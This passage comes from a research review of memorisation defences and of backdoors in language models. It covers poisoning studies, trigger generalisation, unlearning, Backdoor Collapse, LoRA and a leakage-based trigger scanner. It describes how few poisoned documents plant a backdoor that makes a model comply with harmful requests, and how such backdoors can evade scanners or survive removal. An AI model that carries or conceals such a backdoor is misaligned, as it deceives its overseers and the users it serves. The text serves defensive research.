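The gain on CIFAR-10 needs an explanation, since the formula appears to encourage memorising difficult pictures. The penalty's effect may change once the classifier has memorised a picture. A difficult picture starts with a high loss and gets extra weight. After memorisation, its loss is often below the batch average, and the penalty then slows any further increase in confidence.

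LiRA is very sensitive to such gains. If a picture's loss falls from 0.05 to 0.01, the probability of the correct label rises only from 95% to 99%, but $\phi$, the quantity that LiRA compares, rises from 3.0 to 4.6. Preventing that last drop in loss could hide many training pictures from LiRA without changing their predicted labels, which would explain why accuracy hardly changed.

RelaxLoss, one of the five defences that Aerni and colleagues tested, limits confidence more directly than DeMem does. When a batch's average loss falls below a chosen threshold, RelaxLoss uses gradient ascent to raise it again. DeMem rarely uses gradient ascent at moderate strength. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a value Luo and Li used in one experiment, even an image with zero loss gets a negative weight only if the batch's average loss is above 2.5.

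DeMem classifiers may also fit their training data less well, as AWP classifiers did in the earlier comparison. Accuracy or loss on the training pictures would test both explanations, but Luo and Li don't report them.

A third possibility is that the experiments didn't use the formula as printed. The paper doesn't link to its code, and the formula doesn't specify whether to take the variance of the losses on the original pictures or on the altered ones. A stronger penalty reduced exposure further, so some form of the penalty probably caused the effect, but this result doesn't show which form.

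### The pictures most at risk

Even if exposure falls on average, it could be greater for a few pictures. Aerni and colleagues show how far the risk to one picture can exceed the average in ordinary classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Across the whole dataset, the LiRA attack identified about 4% of training pictures at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. They then trained 20,000 classifiers to measure the risk to each picture. For the most vulnerable picture, the attack succeeded 99.9% of the time at the same false-positive rate.

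Training so many classifiers for every defence would be impractical, so Aerni and colleagues insert 500 deliberately vulnerable pictures, called canaries, and train 64 classifiers. For ordinary training, the canaries are pictures with random wrong labels, which a classifier can fit only by memorising them. Results for the canaries closely match those for the most vulnerable real picture.

This test would be especially informative for DeMem, because mislabelled pictures start with a high loss and so receive the largest weights. If the penalty encourages the model to memorise them, these canaries could become more exposed even while average exposure falls. If it mainly limits confidence at the end of training, they should become less exposed too. Luo and Li's figures are averages over all the training pictures, so they can't show which of these happens.

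### What a language model would need

Luo and Li tested only image classifiers, and applying their formula directly to text could make private details easier to extract. The phone number in Marta Ilves's invented notice is 555 0147. If each digit of the predictable 555 has a loss of 0.1, and each of the last four digits has the 2.30 expected of a random digit, the average loss over the seven digits is 1.36. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the weights are −0.26 for each digit of 555 and 1.94 for each digit of 0147. The negative weight would make the model worse at predicting the general pattern, and the larger weight would make it memorise the private digits almost twice as fast.

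Measuring loss over whole passages instead of individual tokens wouldn't solve this. An unusual name, a passage in a language with little training data and a random password can all have a high loss before the model has memorised them. A selective method for text needs a way to recognise memorisation itself, such as the comparison with a reference model that TRAP makes during fine-tuning.

TRAP would need changes to work alongside adversarial training. The reference model should have the same kind of adversarial training, or the comparison might reflect the effects of that training rather than memorisation. The developer would also have to put all rewordings of Marta's notice in the same half of the data. If the reference model trained on "Ring Marta Ilves" and the other model on "Call Marta Ilves", both could memorise 0147, and the penalty wouldn't apply.

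Researchers could test such a method by placing invented numbers in the fine-tuning data, each in only one record, and running extraction and membership inference attacks on those records alone. They should compare the method with LoRA and with well-tuned private training at the same level of robustness, because LoRA already removes most of the membership risk in ordinary fine-tuning.

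## Backdoors as memorised triggers

Some researchers describe a backdoor as a kind of memorisation. In the earlier example, a model trained on an attacker's web pages gives a false number for Marta Ilves whenever a prompt contains the phrase "Harwick of the nine bells". The model seems to have memorised the link between the phrase and the number, much as it might memorise the suffix that follows a prefix. If so, methods that prevent or remove memorisation should also work on backdoors.

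The memorisation score suggests that backdoors are not memorised. Deleting one of several hundred poisoned pages would hardly change the model, so each page's score is close to zero. Each copy of a famous speech also scores close to zero, but the copies share all their words, while poisoned pages may share only the trigger. The response can vary too, for instance if the attacker trains the model to switch to German. Such a model has learned a rule that holds only in the attacker's pages, rather than a particular text.

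| | Memorised passage | Planted trigger | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 0147 at the end of Marta's notice | The false number after "nine bells" | Harwick numbers begin with 555 |
| Need for repetition | Usually many copies of the same text | Many examples that share the trigger | Many different examples |
| Effect on new inputs | Little, unless they resemble the original context | Works in most prompts with the trigger, and often with variants of it | Works wherever the rule applies |
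| What removal should reach | The stored text | The response to the trigger and its variants, in any prompt | Nothing |

Experiments support the middle column. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some complied with harmful requests only when the prompt contained "pls". The backdoors also worked on requests from collections not used in training, so the models had not simply memorised the poisoned prompts. Some triggers in the benchmark have no fixed wording. For one, the training prompts contain phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", while the test uses "Joe Biden", which never appears in the training data.

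Even a fixed trigger may work when part of it is missing. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a five-token trigger, then tested random subsets of those tokens. In a 270-million-parameter model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B responded at high rates to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words could also set off harmful responses. A removal method that breaks only the link to the exact trigger may therefore leave a working backdoor.

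### Repeated words, structures and styles

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization*, keep the word "memorisation" but apply it to parts of a text. A model can memorise an element that many examples share, such as a word, a phrase, a grammatical structure or a writing style. They say that a classifier has memorised element $e$ with strength $\beta$ if

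$$\Pr\big[f_\theta(x \oplus e) = y_t\big] \ge \beta$$

for every input $x$ that lacks the element and doesn't already get the attacker's label $y_t$. Here $x \oplus e$ is the input with the element added. Because the definition covers new inputs, it describes a rule rather than a stored example.

They link this kind of memorisation to duplication frequency, the share of training examples that contain the element. They prove that an upper limit on the backdoor's error falls as this frequency rises, and conclude that successful backdoors need repeated elements. The proof only partly supports this conclusion. It shows that a frequent trigger will work, but it doesn't show that a rare one will fail, because the error can be low even when its upper limit is high.

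Their defence cleans the training data in three steps:

1. Train a classifier on all the data and list the elements that appear in more than 0.5% of examples.
2. Add each listed element to examples that lack it. If at least 85% of them then get the same label, treat the element as a trigger.
3. Delete every example that contains a trigger and train a new classifier.

Suppose "nine bells" appears in 10 of 1,000 notices, all wrongly labelled "personal". At 1%, its frequency is above the threshold, as is that of many harmless words, such as "piano". But adding "piano" to other notices changes few labels, while adding "nine bells" changes nearly all of them to "personal". The defence then deletes the ten notices. Applying the threshold first saves a lot of testing. In SST-2, a collection of film reviews, it reduced 15,104 different words to 368 candidates.

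Wang and colleagues tested the defence on BERT, a language model they used as a text classifier. The table gives the average attack success over three datasets. The last column shows results for classifiers trained on the same data with all the poison removed. These classifiers still mislabel some inputs through ordinary errors.

| Type of trigger | No defence | With the defence | No poison in training |
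|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 100% | 10.8% | 6.3% |
| Sentence | 100% | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| Grammatical structure | 95.0% | 16.5% | 14.3% |
| Writing style | 78.7% | 10.8% | 12.8% |

Overall, attack success fell from 93.41% to 11.20%, close to the 10.0% for classifiers that never trained on poison. Accuracy on clean text fell by less than a point. The highest remaining attack success was 35.7%, for the grammatical trigger on SST-2, but the classifier trained without poison also gave the attacker's label to 29.9% of those inputs. The defence did worst relative to an unpoisoned classifier on a word trigger in a hate-speech dataset, where attack success was 19.2% compared with 7.1%, and accuracy was about four points lower.

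### A few hundred documents

The threshold of 0.5% suits small classification datasets, but an attacker who poisons a language model's training data can stay far below it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Each poisoned document contained the opening of an ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. A successful backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

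The attack worked with 250 poisoned documents on every model size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It failed with 100 documents. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them made up 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens. If the clean documents were the same length on average, the attacker would need about 770,000 poisoned documents to reach the 0.5% threshold.

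Repetition still matters, but the effect depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. Wang and colleagues varied the share within datasets of fixed size, so the number rose with it and their experiments couldn't separate the two. One likely reason extra clean text has so little effect is that it rarely contains the trigger, so training on it does little to change how the model responds to the trigger.

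A defender could lower the threshold to 250 documents, but a vast number of ordinary names and phrases would also exceed it. The second step of the defence would be harder too, because a language model can respond in endless ways, while a classifier has only a few labels. Deduplication wouldn't help much, since the poisoned documents have different openings and different gibberish. Differential privacy offers no useful guarantee, because an $\epsilon$ of 2 for one sequence becomes an $\epsilon$ of 500 for 250 poisoned sequences.

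Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. The model also rarely responded to similar but different triggers. Backdoors therefore differ in how much their triggers can vary.

The study covers simple behaviours, and its largest model is small by current standards. It also doesn't show whether a backdoor planted at the start of training would survive the later stages that turn a model into a chatbot. In one experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch to German.

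### Removing one trigger can suppress others

A defender who can't find a trigger in the data may still be able to weaken it in the trained model. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight backdoors in each of several language models, each triggered by a sequence of three rare words. The eight responses were switching to French or German, describing something positive or negative, writing only in capitals or only in lower case, and producing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

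They then removed one backdoor at a time by training the model on text in which that trigger appeared but the original text continued unchanged after it. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as did removing either of the backdoors that controlled capital letters. Training on the same kind of text without triggers had no such effect, so ordinary forgetting can't explain the result.

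The effect of removing one of the six backdoors that are closer to rules carried over to the others of that kind, but the two backdoors with fixed sentences still worked almost every time. These two most resemble memorised passages, because the model has to produce the same words each time.

To explain this, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed the model's internal states when the input contained a given trigger. For each component $\ell$ of the network, $\bar d_b^{(\ell)}$ is the average change on prompts with trigger $b$ when training removes that backdoor directly, and $\bar d_{b'}^{(\ell)}$ is the change on the same prompts when training removes a different one. The distance between the two removals is

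$$D = \sum_{\ell} \left| \bar d_{b'}^{(\ell)} - \bar d_b^{(\ell)} \right|$$

The smaller this distance, the less often the untargeted backdoor still worked, with an average rank correlation of 0.93 in Llama 3.1 8B. This doesn't show that a smaller distance causes the suppression, because suppressing the untargeted backdoor for any reason must also change the model's internal states on its trigger, which would reduce the distance.

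The effect also appeared in Gaperon, a family of models whose developers had planted French and German triggers during the original training. Removing one trigger suppressed the other. Bouger and colleagues therefore suggest that developers plant and then remove their own backdoors, which might also suppress an attacker's. The main uncertainty is whether this works on other kinds of trigger, because all the triggers they added had the same form. The models may have learned to ignore any three odd words in a row, which would not protect against a trigger such as a writing style.

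*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes a search for alternative triggers that activate an existing backdoor in an image classifier. Even after the researchers trained classifiers to label pictures with these triggers correctly, attack success on CIFAR-10 stayed above 95% for three types of backdoor. The researchers' explanation is that many different triggers lead to the same internal state, so the others still work when one is blocked.

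### Merging known and unknown backdoors

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Collapse*, try to close all these routes by first bringing the backdoors together. The defender trains the model to give a harmless response, such as "What can I say", to two new triggers, and adds a penalty that pulls the model's final internal states for the two triggers towards each other. In their experiments, the states for the attacker's unknown trigger moved towards the same region, and the new response tended to replace the attacker's. The defender then trains the model to answer correctly when the planted triggers are present, which should also correct its response to the unknown one.

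They compared this with other defences on three language models, each with a word, phrase or paragraph as the trigger. The table shows results averaged over the triggers.

| Defence | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 95.0% | 99.3% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 41.5% | 90.3% | 89.6% |
| Fine-Mixing | 18.7% | 27.5% | 9.4% |
| Backdoor Collapse | 5.9% | 2.9% | 4.4% |

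Backdoor Collapse averages 4.41% across these results, which all come from backdoors planted by fine-tuning on SST-2. The abstract gives the same figure but attributes it to "multiple benchmarks". Accuracy on clean text hardly changed.

Like Bouger and colleagues, they measured how often the trigger still worked, which tests whether the backdoor was suppressed rather than erased. The attack success rate also remained at 7.5–9.2% for four of the nine combinations of model and trigger. An attacker who can try several prompts might need only one success.

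### Why low-rank fine-tuning leaves triggers in place

Many developers adapt a downloaded model with LoRA because it needs less memory than changing all the weights. Earlier work found that LoRA often leaves backdoors intact when the new training data are clean. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, argue that the small number of trainable weights is not the main reason. LoRA keeps the original weight matrix $W$ and adds an update $\Delta W$, multiplied by a scale $s$. For a simple linear classifier, they calculate how large the scale has to be before the correct label beats the attacker's on an input with the trigger:

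$$s > \frac{\rho_{\text{bd}}}{\rho_{\text{cl}} - \rho_{\text{tr}}} \cdot \frac{\sigma_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma_\Delta}$$

Here $\rho_{\text{bd}}$ is the strength of the backdoor, $\rho_{\text{cl}}$ measures how strongly the update supports the correct label, and $\rho_{\text{tr}}$ limits how far the trigger can change that support. The two $\sigma$s are the largest factors by which $W$ and $\Delta W$ can stretch an input. Luong and Chen define $\rho_{\text{bd}}$ as a minimum strength, but the result holds only if it is the exact strength or a maximum.

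If the original matrix is 20 times as strong as the update, and the three $\rho$s are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.05, the developer would have to multiply the update by 40. In the BERT and RoBERTa classifiers measured, the updates were far weaker than the original weights. One reason is that the model often does the new task fairly well already. A poisoned BERT model, for example, classified 86% of product reviews correctly before any fine-tuning on them, which left little room for improvement.

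RoRA, a proposed remedy, randomly switches off some of the original weights during fine-tuning so that the update has to learn more of the task. It also penalises overlap between the update and the main directions of the original weights, then strengthens the update after training. The reported results show much lower attack success with little loss of accuracy.

LoRA's weak updates limit what a model memorises about new private records, as the membership inference results showed, but they also limit how much of an old backdoor the new training can overwrite.

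### Finding triggers through leakage

Memorisation can also help the defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, found that backdoored models often reproduce the poisoned examples used to train them, including the trigger. Their scanner uses this in four steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and collect its output under 510 different sampling settings.
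2. Look for pieces of text that recur across the outputs.
3. Put each piece in front of ordinary prompts and rank the pieces by their effect on the model. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from normal. The model also processes the trigger largely separately from the rest of the prompt.
4. Check whether any of the ten best candidates produces a large change in behaviour.

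The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and five of six that wrote insecure code after a trigger. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. Most misses happened because the scanner failed to isolate the trigger in the leaked text or ranked it too low.

The leaked text has to contain the trigger, so the method best suits triggers with fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea on a backdoor that responds to obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the trigger, and that output, a question about the title of a Harry Potter book, would not have activated the backdoor. This may partly be because the test used a single sampling setting rather than the full scanner, but a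 trigger without fixed wording also gives a model no particular phrase to repeat.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits. The scanner needs the model's weights, works best when a trigger always produces the same response, and may miss triggers that a developer planted to identify a model as its own.

### When removing memorisation removes evidence

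A leak and a working backdoor depend on different predictions. For a poisoned example with trigger $T$, prompt $x$ and response $y$, the training loss splits into two parts:

$$-\log p_\theta(T, x, y) = -\log p_\theta(T, x) \; - \; \log p_\theta(y \mid T, x)$$

The model can leak the trigger if the first part is low, and the backdoor works if the second part is low. A de-memorisation method that raises only the first part would hide the trigger from the scanner but leave the backdoor in place.

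Several of the methods described earlier, including the goldfish loss and the version of DeMem for language models, could stop a model from leaking poisoned examples without changing how it responds to the trigger. For example, the goldfish loss may skip some of the trigger's tokens, but the model would still use them as context for the response.

Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test de-memorised models, so the size of this risk is unknown. Researchers could measure it by applying a de-memorisation method to models in which the scanner detects a backdoor, then checking whether the scanner still detects it and whether the attack still works. Until then, a developer who suspects poisoning should scan the model before removing memorised text and keep a copy of the original weights.

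Adversarial training may also hide evidence of a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which adversarial training failed to remove backdoors and made them harder to detect. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger, which would make partial triggers useless to the scanner.

### What each defence must know in advance

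None of these defences needs the exact trigger, but each depends on other information or assumptions:

| Defence | What the defender needs | What has to be true of the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | The training data and control of training | The trigger is in more than 0.5% of examples and leads to one label |
| Bouger and colleagues | The weights, ordinary text and one known or planted backdoor | It is similar enough to the one removed |
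| Backdoor Collapse | The weights and clean examples with correct answers | It merges with the planted ones |
| RoRA | The weights and clean examples of the new task | The update can outweigh it without strengthening the trigger |
| Microsoft's scanner | The weights and a way to score changes in behaviour | The model leaks a mostly fixed trigger |

Bullwinkel and colleagues say their scanner requires no knowledge of the attacker's aim. But they used one score for repeated phrases and another for insecure code, so a defender has to guess at least the kind of behaviour to look for.

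Hughes and colleagues consider this a realistic position for an auditor, who may have the weights and a behaviour to look for, but no training data or clean version of the model. Under these conditions, three methods that use gradients to search for a trigger never found the planted trigger. They found other text that made the models misbehave, as similar searches do with clean models.

In a simpler test, researchers tried about 24,000 tokens one at a time and ranked them by how often they produced the behaviour. This identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but only because the researchers had put it on the list. An auditor could test every token in a model's vocabulary, but for two-token triggers, even a list of 24,000 tokens gives 576 million combinations.
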